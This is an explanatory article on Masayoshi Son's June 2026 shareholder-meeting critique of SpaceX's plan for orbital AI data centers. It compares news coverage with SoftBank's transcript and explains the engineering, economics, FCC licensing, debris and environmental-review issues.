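# Masayoshi Son's case against Elon Musk's plan for data centers in space

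## What is a data center in space, and why would anyone build one?

On 23 June 2026, Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, told shareholders in Tokyo that he saw little gain in putting AI data centers in orbit, as Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX plans to do. He said SoftBank would start building on the ground now.

Son, who is 68, runs SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company. It made a fortune on businesses such as the Chinese retailer Alibaba and has since put large sums into the chip designer Arm and into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The meeting was held by a subsidiary, SoftBank Corp., a listed telecoms operator that now also builds AI data centers in Japan. SoftBank's *第40回定時株主総会* (2026), the company's transcript of the meeting, lists Son as its founder and a director.

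Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. SpaceX launches rockets and runs Starlink, a network of more than 10,000 satellites that provides internet access. In February 2026 it bought xAI, the AI company Musk had founded three years earlier, in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX went public in June, less than a month before Son spoke. *Softbank CEO dismisses Elon Musk's extraterrestrial data center idea* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls it the biggest stock market listing in history.

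### What a data center on the ground contains

An AI data center does its computing on chips that perform many multiplications at once, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, describes how these chips make up a facility of one gigawatt, or a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Four to eight GPUs sit in a server, and dozens of servers fill a rack, a cabinet that draws about 120 kilowatts. The facility contains some 8,000 racks, densely connected by cables.

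The industry measures data centers in watts because each new generation of chips does more work for the same electricity, so a count of chips soon loses its meaning. Power also determines most of what surrounds the chips, including the size of the grid connection, the number of transformers, and the amount of cooling, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In 2024 the largest sites drew around 100 megawatts (a tenth of a gigawatt), and a few plans approached a gigawatt. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) estimates that American data centers could need more than 100 gigawatts by 2035.

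The chips use this power for two kinds of work. The first is training, which builds a model. The computer processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that store what it has learned. For the largest models, this takes several months and hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which must keep exchanging results. Van Berkel cites estimates that, for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, communication between chips took 20% to 50% of the training time, depending on the generation of GPU.

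Inference is the use of a finished model. Someone types a question, and the model produces an answer one word or part of a word at a time. A small group of chips can handle this alone, and thousands of such groups can work side by side while exchanging little data. That makes inference easier than training to do in orbit, where nobody can run a cable between racks.

### How one in orbit would work

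An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, that carries AI chips and runs them on solar power. According to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), such chips on Earth depend on grid power, active cooling, dense networks and human maintenance. In orbit, solar panels replace the grid, radiators replace the cooling plant, and lasers replace the network cables, but technicians are harder to replace.

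Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,300 watts per square meter. Van Berkel assumes that solar panels turn 30% of it into electricity, or about 400 watts per square meter. At that rate, the 250 square meters of panel on SpaceX's next generation of Starlink satellite would yield 100 kilowatts, close to what one rack consumes. One large satellite can therefore power roughly one rack, which is why van Berkel's model of a one-gigawatt data center in orbit has 8,000 satellites.

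The solar panels produce power only in sunlight, and a satellite in an ordinary low orbit passes through the Earth's shadow every time it goes around. Designers therefore favor the dawn-dusk orbit, which passes nearly over the poles and follows the line between day and night. The Sun is always to one side of the satellite, so the Earth rarely blocks it. The plane of the orbit has to turn once a year to keep facing the Sun as the Earth travels around it. Otherwise, it would drift out of alignment within weeks. The gravity of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane at exactly this rate if the orbit has the right combination of height and tilt.

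How constant the sunlight is depends on the orbit's height. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) puts the lowest dawn-dusk orbit that never enters the Earth's shadow at about 1,600 km. Google's researchers prefer a lower orbit, at around 650 km, where power is only nearly continuous but launches cost less and signals travel a shorter distance. They describe their design, Project Suncatcher, in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025).

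All the power that the solar panels supply to the chips must leave the satellite as heat. There is no air or water outside to carry it off, so pipes take it from the chips to a radiator, a panel that emits it as infrared light. Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) calculate in *Why we should train AI in space* that a square meter of radiator at 20°C emits about 770 watts, counting both faces. It also absorbs some 137 watts from the Sun and the Earth, so the net loss is 633 watts. At that temperature, a satellite with one rack's worth of chips would need around 160 square meters of radiator, about half the area of solar panel that their design would need for the same power. A hotter radiator can be much smaller, because emission rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature.

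Lasers would replace the cables that connect machines in a data center on the ground. Satellites can already pass data to each other by laser, but the links on the market carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want about 10,000 to match a data center on the ground. They would therefore fly the satellites close together. The light that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance, so at short range enough arrives to use the same fast transceivers as ground data centers. In their example, 81 satellites fly within a circle one kilometer in radius, with 100 to 200 meters between neighbors. In a laboratory bench test, the team sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short stretch of air. The satellites would exchange data with the ground by radio at first and later by laser.

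Feilden and colleagues proposed a single five-gigawatt structure instead of a swarm, with containers full of chips docked to a central spine and a solar array four kilometers on each side. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) combines the separate parts into panels, with the chips between a layer of solar cells and a layer of radiator. EU Space, the European Union's space office, says that such concepts are still competing, that there are no common standards and that the technology is not fully ready.

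### The case its supporters make

Every supporter's first argument is plentiful power. Averaged over the year, a solar farm in the United States produces about 24% of what its panels could deliver in full sun, because of night, cloud and a low Sun. Feilden and colleagues expect more than 95% in a dawn-dusk orbit, where sunlight is about 40% stronger, so the same panel would produce more than five times the energy. Google's researchers say a panel in orbit can produce up to eight times as much as one on the ground at middle latitudes. The physics behind these figures is sound, but they only compare one panel with another. A company on the ground could also get five times the energy by buying five panels and some batteries, and the figures don't show whether that would cost more than putting one panel into orbit.

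An orbital data center would also need no cooling water, no grid connection and no land apart from its ground stations, and it would have no neighbors to object to it. Feilden and colleagues estimate that a 40-megawatt site on Earth uses 1.7 million tons of cooling water in ten years. They also write that large energy and infrastructure projects in Western countries often take a decade or more to get past permits, rights of way and environmental reviews. One of their examples is xAI, which brought in mobile gas generators for its Memphis data center because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. Musk made a similar argument when SpaceX bought xAI, citing limits on power and cooling and the constraints that communities impose, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX Acquires xAI, Betting on Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

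*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) also cites global reach as a reason, since a constellation can serve users anywhere. This is a stronger argument for inference than for training, because no users are waiting for answers during training.

The claim about water is hard to dispute. The claim about permits is weaker than it looks, because satellites need licenses too. SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin have both had to apply to the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator. Feilden and colleagues concede that an operator must also show that the risk of collisions is low enough. Data centers in space would also face some opposition. Van Berkel warns that the heat they emit would cause major problems for infrared astronomy.

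### From Asimov to Starcloud

The idea grew out of an older one, solar power stations in space, which Isaac Asimov described in his 1941 short story "Reason". The problem with such stations has always been that much of the energy is lost on the way to Earth. Philip Johnston, who heads the American startup Starcloud, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *Greetings, Earthlings* that his company began with this problem. Most new power projects on Earth were being built to supply data centers anyway, so the company decided to put the data center in space, near the power source. A question to an AI model and its answer come to a few thousand bytes, which are far easier to send to the ground than a gigawatt of power.

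Others had proposed data centers in space earlier. *Server Sky* (Lofstrom, 2021) dates from 2009, despite the year in the journal's archive. It described paper-thin satellites weighing seven grams each, little more than a solar cell with chips around its edge. Thousands would fly together in arrays about 100 meters across, at a height of 6,400 km. Lofstrom thought the savings on racks, land and buildings alone might pay for the launch.

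A company named ConnectX took up the idea a few years later. Fortune (2015) reported its argument that servers in orbit would have free solar power and could run faster without overheating because space is cold. The second claim is a common mistake. Space is cold, but a vacuum insulates, as it does in a thermos flask, so a server in orbit sheds heat only as fast as its radiators allow. The article correctly identified the price of a launch as the main obstacle.

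Europe came next with ASCEND, a feasibility study funded by the European Commission and led by the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space. It ran from January 2023 to April 2024 and proposed starting with 10 megawatts and reaching one gigawatt in orbit by 2050. The official record, CORDIS's *Advanced Space Cloud for European Net zero emissions and Data sovereignty*, reports "encouraging results" that need further study. Feilden and colleagues overstate this when they cite ASCEND as a finding by the Commission that orbital data centers will significantly reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The study came from a consortium that included satellite and rocket makers, and according to Thales Alenia Space (2024), the reduction depends on a new launcher with a tenth of the emissions over its life cycle.

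A September 2024 paper by Feilden and colleagues brought the idea into the AI business. It was the founding document of Starcloud, then called Lumen Orbit. Lofstrom had proposed satellites weighing grams, and ASCEND had planned over decades, but Starcloud wanted gigawatt-scale data centers soon, to train the largest AI models. The plan depended on giant reusable rockets that would carry 100 tons for about $5 million, far below any price offered at the time.

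Starcloud launched its first satellite in November 2025. It had five GPUs and about one kilowatt of power, a millionth of a gigawatt, and it trained small models and ran a version of Google's Gemini. Johnston himself said in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that "calling it a data center is a stretch". Starcloud plans to follow it with a 10-kilowatt satellite, and then one of about 200 kilowatts in 2028. Google announced Project Suncatcher, also in November 2025, and Beals (2025) promised two prototype satellites by early 2027 in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*. China already had more satellites, with 12 working in what it calls the Three-Body Computing Constellation, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* In early 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million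 satellites.

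## What exactly did Son say?

A few months after SpaceX applied to launch its million satellites, a shareholder in SoftBank Corp. asked whether the company planned anything similar. The question came from the audience near the end of an almost two-hour meeting at the Tokyo International Forum. It was not one of the nine questions SoftBank had chosen to answer from the 70 it received beforehand, so Son and the company's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, probably replied without a script.

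The fullest written record of their replies is SoftBank's Japanese transcript. It reduces each question to a heading, in this case "On building AI data centers in outer space", so the shareholder's exact words are missing. The answers read as continuous speech. The editors occasionally added bracketed words to clarify a reference, but the document contains no note that they shortened any answers. SoftBank (2026) left the exchange about space out of its English summary of the meeting, so most readers outside Japan have had to rely on news reports, which differ from the transcript on several points that matter to the argument.

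### Miyakawa's reply

Miyakawa, who chaired the meeting, answered first. He said a data center in space was conceivable as a way to generate more power, but getting rid of heat there was very difficult in many respects. He based this on SoftBank's work on satellites and on high-altitude platform stations, uncrewed aircraft that carry mobile-phone antennas through the stratosphere. One had flown for 12 days and five hours that spring, from New Mexico to the coast of Brazil. Miyakawa was the company's chief technology officer for 15 years, so his warning deserves some weight, although he gave no figures.

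Son said Musk would of course get data centers into space in the end, though there were many problems to solve. He said SoftBank would not enter the business in the near future. Japan's data centers were still meager compared with what the rest of the world was building, and he thought SoftBank should expand them first.

SoftBank is a SpaceX customer, so Miyakawa had grounds for his confidence in Musk beyond politeness toward a rival. In April 2026 SoftBank began offering a service that connects phones to Starlink satellites where there is no ordinary signal. It had also developed a laser communication device with a Japanese government institute, and the device was due to launch on a SpaceX rocket around November.

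He then asked for the view of SoftBank Group, the parent company, and Son took over.

### Son's argument

Son first called Musk a great reformer with a real ability to break through technical barriers. He then asked what there was to gain from a data center in space. The biggest benefit he saw was cheaper or plentiful electricity.

But Son said electricity was only about 7% of the total cost of running an AI data center, with chips and other things making up the rest. Even if moving to space halved the electricity cost, the operator would have to weigh that saving against the cost of getting everything into orbit, the maintenance, and the communication delay caused by distance.

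Suppose a data center costs $100 over its lifetime. By Son's figures, about $7 of this pays for electricity, and halving the bill saves $3.50. Orbit is worthwhile only if launch, maintenance and the other drawbacks add less than that. Even free electricity would raise the limit to only $7. The argument is strong because it caps the benefit without requiring an estimate of launch costs. But it depends on the 7%, and Son gave no source for that number and no figures for any of the added costs.

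His wording also leaves some doubt about what the 7% is a share of. The figure makes sense only as a share of the total cost of ownership, which spreads the price of chips and buildings over their years of use and adds electricity and upkeep. "Running" a data center suggests operating expenses, normally electricity, staff and repairs, but Son counted chips in the other 93%, and companies buy chips up front.

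Son then said that whatever proved possible in space, large-scale results would take ten years or more. He argued that the next ten or so years mattered overwhelmingly more in the fight over AI than what came after, and that the internet's winners had also been almost settled in its first ten or so years. SoftBank would therefore rather start building up an overwhelming capacity to construct data centers on Earth now than wait for space, where nobody knew how things would turn out. He finished with the Japanese proverb *sente hisshō*, which means that whoever moves first is sure to win.

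Son's argument about time does not depend on his argument about cost. If he is right that orbital data centers will come too late, it does not matter whether electricity's share of the cost is 7% or 20%. His case depends on the cost argument only if he is wrong about the timing.

Neither argument addresses the second benefit Son named, that electricity in space might be plentiful. He discussed only its price. If a company cannot get power from the grid, its chips earn nothing, however small its electricity bill would have been. Miyakawa had described the benefit as greater generating capacity and had not mentioned price. Son could still reply that enough power will be available on the ground, but he did not say so at the meeting.

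Son also said nothing about heat, the one technical difficulty that Miyakawa had singled out. He doubted that putting data centers in orbit was worth the trouble, but did not claim that it was impossible.

### "The next few years"

Bloomberg published the story within hours. Min Jeong Lee (2026), in *SoftBank's Son dismisses Musk’s idea for orbital data centres*, summarized the cost argument without the 7% figure and quoted Son as saying that "the next few years" would matter far more than events "a decade or so from now." Fortune and Gizmodo repeated the quotation, which became the best-known line of the exchange.

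In the transcript, Son uses the same Japanese expression, *jū-sū-nen* ("ten and some years"), for two periods he contrasts. He says that what happens ten-odd years from now matters less than the ten-odd years in front of us. Bloomberg translated the first as "a decade or so" and the second as "the next few years". Without *jū*, which means "ten", the expression would mean "a few years".

The slip may have been an interpreter's rather than Bloomberg's. The Executive Brief's *Masayoshi Son questions Musk's orbital AI data centers, calling the economics upside-down*, which draws on a different, unnamed report, quotes Son as saying, "The winner will be decided in the next some years." The awkward English reads like live interpretation. The article also has Son recommending a "near-sighted perspective", perhaps an attempt at the Japanese phrase for "right in front of us", which literally means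 "before one's eyes". An interpreter who missed the "ten" could account for both versions. Son may also have spoken less clearly than the transcript suggests, and SoftBank's editors may have tidied up his words. The transcript is still the better guide, since the expression occurs three times in quick succession, the last time in the comparison with the internet.

The difference affects how strongly Son's argument rules out orbital data centers. If the next few years decide the contest, a technology that needs ten cannot influence it. If the decisive period lasts ten-odd years, it ends around 2040, while Son's own estimate for large-scale results in space, "ten years or more", starts at 2036. On his figures, orbital data centers could arrive before the contest is over. He plainly did not expect them to, but the two dates are a few years apart at most, and the Bloomberg version makes the gap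 look much wider.

### Other differences from the transcript

Most reports also dropped the word "plentiful". Lee's account for Bloomberg gives slashing electricity costs as the main advantage of space. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son dismisses Musk’s space data centres as an AI-race bet* (2026) goes further and says Son argued that cheaper electricity is the "single advantage". The omission is understandable because Son discussed only the cost of power, but it hides a gap in his reasoning. A reader who knows only these versions would think Son had answered the whole case for orbit, when he had mentioned the availability of power without discussing it.

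Several reports made his conclusion about cost firmer than it was. The Japanese word he used, *semegiai*, describes a struggle between two opposing sides. Son was saying that the drawbacks would count against the savings, but he did not say which would be greater. Lee's "trade-off" is close to this. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune that the extra costs cancel out the savings, and The Executive Brief reported that they outweigh the savings. Son may well have believed this, given where his argument was heading, but he offered no calculation to prove it.

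Son's criticism sounded harsher as more outlets reported it. Miami Herald's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son offers stinging critique of Elon Musk's AI bet* reports that Son told shareholders the plan is a losing bet. The newspaper cited Fortune, which had cited Bloomberg, so its account was third-hand and relied on a translation. In Taiwan, TechNews' *孫正義批馬斯克太空資料中心毫無意義，AI 競賽只會在地球決勝負* (2026) has the words "completely meaningless" in its headline. The closest Son came to saying this was to ask what there was to gain, and he then named a benefit. TechNews did include the 7%, which Bloomberg had left out, and correctly gave it as a share of overall infrastructure cost.

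Others applied the percentage, or the general point, to the wrong total. The subheading of The Business Times' *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son dismisses Musk's idea for orbital data centres* (2026) describes power as a tiny fraction of "total operating expense". The Executive Brief also refers to operating costs and includes chips among them. Operating expenses ordinarily exclude the purchase price of chips, so electricity makes up a much larger share of them. Checking Son's figure against that total would make him look badly wrong about a claim he didn't make.

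Coverage was also unclear about the occasion. Son spoke at the meeting of SoftBank Corp. on Tuesday 23 June, and its parent, SoftBank Group, met the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez distinguishes the two meetings. The Executive Brief refers only to "SoftBank's annual shareholder meeting" and introduces Son as founder and chief executive, which would lead most readers to think of the parent company. Gizmodo's *Softbank CEO Shoots Down Musk’s Plan for Orbital Data Centers* calls it an investors event. In South Korea, Won-yul Lee (2026), in *SoftBank's Son dismisses space-based AI data centers, calls economics unfavorable*, names the right company but puts the meeting on Monday. These small errors make the transcript harder to find, because anyone looking for the remarks would start with the parent company's meeting.

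Son opened with Musk's name and spent his first sentences on Musk's talents, although The Next Web says he did not name his target "at length". The same article suggests that Son sees a rival busy with satellites as distracted from the real contest. That could follow from his argument, but he does not make that point in the transcript.

Miyakawa's remarks were the least fully reported. Lee's report for Bloomberg mentions him only in connection with SoftBank's plans for the American market, and the articles that relied on it leave out his answer about space. Their readers therefore didn't learn that Miyakawa, the executive responsible for SoftBank Corp.'s data centers, had said that cooling in space was hard but that Musk would manage it in the end. The Next Web discusses cooling, but as a concern of scientists.

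### The "false solution" headline and the replies

The description of orbital data centers as "a false solution to a real shortage" comes from a headline, not from Son. It is a translation of the headline of *Data centers en orbite* (2026), which the French technology site Begeek published on 29 June. Jordan Servan's article combines Son's remarks with comments by Kirsten Korosec, Sean O'Kane and Anthony Ha, three journalists at the American site TechCrunch.

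The shortage in the headline is of computing power. Servan argues that the industry needs more of it quickly, that building on Earth is getting harder, and that orbit would take years to help. Son makes the last point in his answer but does not mention a shortage of computing power. Servan's text is also milder than the headline, concluding that the delay is not enough to kill the concept or to solve the crisis.

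Korosec saw some irony in Son's caution, because SoftBank is known for spectacular bets, and the discussion turned to WeWork, the office-rental company on which it lost billions of dollars. Servan thinks this history makes the criticism more telling, since even a habitual gambler is questioning the point of the plan. Son's history is a reason to listen to him, but it has no bearing on whether his numbers are right.

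Musk does not appear to have replied. Won-yul Lee's article can give the impression that he did, because it follows Son's remarks with a section in which Musk insists that AI satellites need no "magic" that doesn't already exist. Musk said this in a 31-minute video he posted on X on 8 June, 15 days before the meeting. In the video, he also called the task "not a particularly hard problem" compared with what SpaceX was already doing. These remarks would not have answered Son's objections anyway, because Son questioned the benefit and the timing, and Miyakawa had already granted that Musk would make the technology work.

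Musk's silence is a little surprising, because the two have clashed before. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, they talked in 2017 about a SoftBank investment in Tesla, but the talks broke down over ownership. When Son went to the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a program of AI data centers led by OpenAI, Musk wrote on X that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured".

Son soon returned to the more distant future. At the parent company's meeting on 24 June, he set a target of raising SoftBank's net asset value, the worth of its holdings after debt, to one quadrillion yen ($6.4 trillion) within 16 years. He called talk of an AI bubble "blasphemy against AI". At a later SoftBank conference in Tokyo, he predicted that building AI would cost $5 trillion a year by 2040, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, but he did not explain how he arrived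 at the figure. These timescales fit the "ten-odd years" in the transcript better than they fit a contest that ends in the next few years.

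## What does SpaceX plan to put in orbit?

In late 2025, Musk proposed launching a million tons of satellites a year, with each ton carrying 100 kilowatts of computing power. That would add 100 gigawatts of capacity a year, roughly what all American data centers could need by 2035. He also predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Neither Son nor Miyakawa mentioned the size of Musk's project.

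Power per ton matters because a rocket can lift only a limited weight. If each ton of satellite supports half as much computing, the same capacity takes twice as many launches. The deadline for the cost prediction falls between late 2027 and late 2028. That leaves little time, because SpaceX does not expect to launch its first data center satellite before the second half of 2027.

### From the application to the stock market

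On 30 January 2026, a few days before it bought xAI, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to put up to a million satellites in orbit, at heights between 500 and 2,000 km. The FCC assigns the radio frequencies that American satellite operators need to control their spacecraft. SpaceX called the project the "SpaceX Orbital Data Center system" in its application and later named the constellation Starmind.

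The FCC's public notice seeking comment on the application quotes SpaceX's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by the energy they use, and a level II civilization uses the whole output of its star. A million satellites of SpaceX's present design would use about one part in three quadrillion of the Sun's output.

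SpaceX also gave more practical reasons. It argued in the application that computing in orbit could avoid the limits on power, land and cooling that AI faces on the ground, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). In its March reply to critics, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX cited "surging demand" for AI computing.

Amazon, one of those critics, called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Amazon had an interest in criticizing SpaceX, because it is building a satellite internet network to compete with Starlink. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, also owns Blue Origin, which applied the same month to launch up to 51,600 data center satellites. But the criticism was reasonable at the time, since Musk did not present a detailed design until June.

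In May, SpaceX filed its S-1, the document that an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Canales (2026) reports in *Starmind* that SpaceX kept its goal of 100 gigawatts a year in the filing and stated that this "will require thousands of launches per year". If each rocket carried 100 tons, a million tons would take 10,000 launches. SpaceX also warned investors that the orbital computing business might never be commercially viable.

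That warning supports Son's case less than it might seem to. Companies list every serious risk they can think of in an S-1, partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. Still, SpaceX told investors that orbital data centers might not work as a business at all, even though Musk had publicly predicted that orbit would soon be the cheapest option.

### The AI1 satellite

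Musk presented the design of the first satellite, AI1, in his 8 June video, three days before SpaceX was due to price its shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*, AI1 would supply its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. Musk compared this with one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which draws about 140 kilowatts on the ground.

The comparison is fair, although AI1's average power is about 14% below what that rack draws. A one-gigawatt data center would need about 8,300 of these satellites, close to the 8,000 in van Berkel's model. But each satellite also has to carry its own power supply, cooling and network equipment, which the building provides for a rack on the ground.

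Most of AI1's size comes from this extra equipment. It measures 70 meters from tip to tip when unfolded, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747-8. The solar panels take up much of that length. If they produce 400 watts per square meter, as van Berkel assumes, 150 kilowatts would require about 375 square meters of panel.

AI1 sheds its heat through up to 110 square meters of radiators, which unfold after launch. Pumps circulate a liquid coolant between the radiators and the chips. The satellite has spare pumping loops in case one fails, and shielding against micrometeoroids, grains of rock fast enough to puncture a pipe and let the coolant escape. Radiating 120 kilowatts would take about 190 square meters at 20°C, the temperature Feilden and colleagues used in their example, so AI1's radiators would have to run considerably hotter.

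SpaceX gives AI1's power density as 70 kilowatts per ton, 30% below the 100 kilowatts per ton in Musk's original arithmetic. The satellite would then weigh about 1.7 tons if the figure refers to average power, or 2.1 tons if it refers to the peak. A million tons of AI1s would provide 70 gigawatts. Reaching 100 gigawatts would take more than 1.4 million tons, over 40% more than Musk said. AI1 is a first design, and later ones may well be lighter.

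AI1 would fly at about 600 km, well below the 1,600 km needed for unbroken sunlight, so it would pass through the Earth's shadow at some times of year.

SpaceX designed the satellite's computing section to work with processors from different manufacturers. This flexibility is useful because SpaceX warned in the S-1 that it could not currently secure enough chips. It is also building a chip factory called Terafab with Tesla to make its own.

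### What the license allows

The FCC's Space Bureau, which handles satellites, granted the application on 25 November 2026, a little less than ten months after SpaceX filed it. The FCC called it the first American authorization for a constellation of data centers in space. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), nine companies have such plans, five of them American, but only SpaceX has approval so far.

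SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites in orbit today. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) cites *The Independent* as saying that this is two-thirds of all active satellites. The million it plans would be about 60 times as many as all operators have now. The bureau found nothing in its rules that limits how many satellites one constellation can have.

SpaceX's FCC license for Starmind is narrow. Riley (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*, explains that it permits a backup radio system, which controllers can use to track a satellite and send it commands in an emergency. The satellites would send nearly all their data by laser, to each other and to the Starlink network, and lasers do not need an FCC license. The radio links have no protection from interference by others, and SpaceX must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference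 itself.

The bureau also approved a smaller range of heights than SpaceX had requested. The satellites may occupy six shells, or bands of altitude, between 500 and 1,002 km. To keep the license, SpaceX must meet four deadlines. If every satellite were an AI1, they would correspond to the following amounts of computing power:

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average computing power |
|---|---|---|
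| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 120 kilowatts |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 gigawatts |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 gigawatts |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 gigawatts |

The first deadline is easy to meet, but the later ones are extremely hard. SpaceX could wait seven years to launch a single satellite, but would then have two years to launch the next 99,999. In the last two years it would have to add 250,000 satellites, or 30 gigawatts, a year. Musk wants to add 100 gigawatts a year, more than three times that rate. SpaceX would then have to launch about 830,000 AI1s a year and would reach the license's satellite limit in about 14 months. To continue at that rate, it would need either much larger satellites or permission for many more.

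Riley reports that missing any of the deadlines would void the license. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that the FCC did not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites, which is hard to reconcile with the 2040 deadline in other reports.

SpaceX would lose little besides the license if it didn't launch the satellites. The FCC has often required satellite companies to post a bond, which they forfeit if they don't launch what they promised, but Canales points out that under new rules SpaceX did not have to post one. It must report twice a year how many satellites it has launched and how many it has taken out of service. The license runs for 15 years from the time SpaceX certifies that the first satellite is working.

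Canales concludes that the evidence supports a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but not hundreds of thousands of satellites. Canales discloses having previously worked at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the application. According to Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026), the FCC expressly left economic viability, computing efficiency and cooling out of its decision. The license therefore removes a legal obstacle for Musk but does not resolve any of Son's objections.

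### Debris and the night sky

Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse the application. The bureau rejected all three petitions but accepted part of the argument about space debris.

A dead satellite in a low orbit slows down as it runs into the upper atmosphere and burns up within a few years. At 1,000 km the air is so thin that it can stay up for centuries, and other spacecraft have to avoid it. The bureau found that SpaceX's debris plan met its rules only for satellites below 600 km. SpaceX must submit a final plan and get the license modified before it launches anything higher.

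This is the most important condition in the order. Four of the six shells lie above 600 km, and Canales reports that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites there. SpaceX can begin with AI1 at or just under 600 km, but it does not yet have permission to build most of the constellation.

SpaceX had also asked to retire some of the higher satellites into disposal orbits, around either the Earth or the Sun, instead of letting them burn up within five years. The bureau postponed that decision because SpaceX had provided too little information. Disposal orbits would avoid the metal particles that burning satellites leave in the upper atmosphere, but satellites parked around the Earth would remain there as potential debris.

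Collisions would be a particular danger because the best orbits for solar power are limited. Smith notes that satellites in dawn-dusk orbits cross the equator at around six in the morning and six in the evening, local time, so a very large number would share the same narrow region. Other operators use this region too. The first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones, according to Boucher (2026) in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*. The astrophysicist Adam Becker told the Associated Press that debris from one collision could start a chain reaction of collisions that would affect everyone in low orbit.

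Astronomers objected that a million large satellites would reflect sunlight and also glow in the infrared, because their radiators have to be hot. The bureau ruled that infrared brightness is outside the scope of a radio license and that it has no jurisdiction over effects on astronomy.

This is a defensible reading of the FCC's job, since Congress created the agency to regulate communications. But the American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency can take these effects into account. The society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and that the decision would undermine decades of federal investment in observatories.

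### Pollution and the missing environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. In July 2026, a coalition of environmental and scientific groups asked the FCC to pause all applications for orbital data centers and conduct a single review of their combined effects. Earthjustice, an environmental law nonprofit, represented the coalition. As Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) explains, the groups were concerned about pollution from launches and from satellites burning up, as well as debris and light.

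The FCC had already proposed, in August 2025, to exempt operations in space from NEPA, on the grounds that they take place outside the United States and have no effects within it. The commissioners voted on the new rules on 30 September 2026, eight weeks before SpaceX received its license. The bureau then cited the rules as its reason for not requiring an environmental assessment of Starmind.

Supporters of the exemption argue that the FCC licenses communications and should not review everything else a satellite does. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made this argument in a letter, which also stressed that the rules on debris remain in force (Neal (2026), in *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order*). A senior FCC official, speaking anonymously, told Pirate Wires that opponents wanted to "trap that entire economy under multi-year environmental review".

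Delay is a real drawback, but the argument about territory is weak for much of what the groups listed. Although a collision at 900 km happens outside the United States, rocket exhaust enters the air above American launch sites, and particles from burned-up satellites spread through an atmosphere that every country shares.

The FCC's decision leaves launches to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rockets and must still assess their effects. But the FAA has proposed waiving NEPA and other environmental laws for launch and reentry licenses, according to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). Its reentry licenses also cover only craft designed to return largely intact, not satellites that burn up. If the FAA adopts the proposal, it is hard to see which American agency would study the combined pollution from launching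 a million satellites and then burning them.

The outcome strengthens one argument for orbit, which is Feilden and colleagues' complaint that large projects on the ground can spend a decade or more on permits. SpaceX got a license in less than ten months, without an environmental study, for a system that could, on paper, use as much power as 120 large nuclear reactors produce. It still needs approval of its debris plan for the higher shells.

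### Kyber Galaxy

Six days after the license, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, the computer that will go into the satellites. Nvidia worked with SpaceX to redesign Vera Rubin, its computing platform for AI data centers, for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Other companies' AI spacecraft may use Kyber Galaxy too (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

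Riley had described AI1 a few days earlier as built around a space version of the Vera Rubin NVL72. On the ground, the NVL72 is a single rack of 72 GPUs, wired so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Putting a whole rack in each satellite keeps the busiest connections on short cables, so a model that fits on one rack could run on a single satellite to answer questions.

A server rack built for use on the ground would have to be modified to survive the shaking of a launch, work without air and tolerate radiation that can corrupt data or damage a chip. Nvidia's involvement makes it more likely that the first satellites will have up-to-date processors suited to these conditions. It is also a sign that the leading maker of AI chips takes the project seriously, though Nvidia earns money from its chips wherever customers put them.

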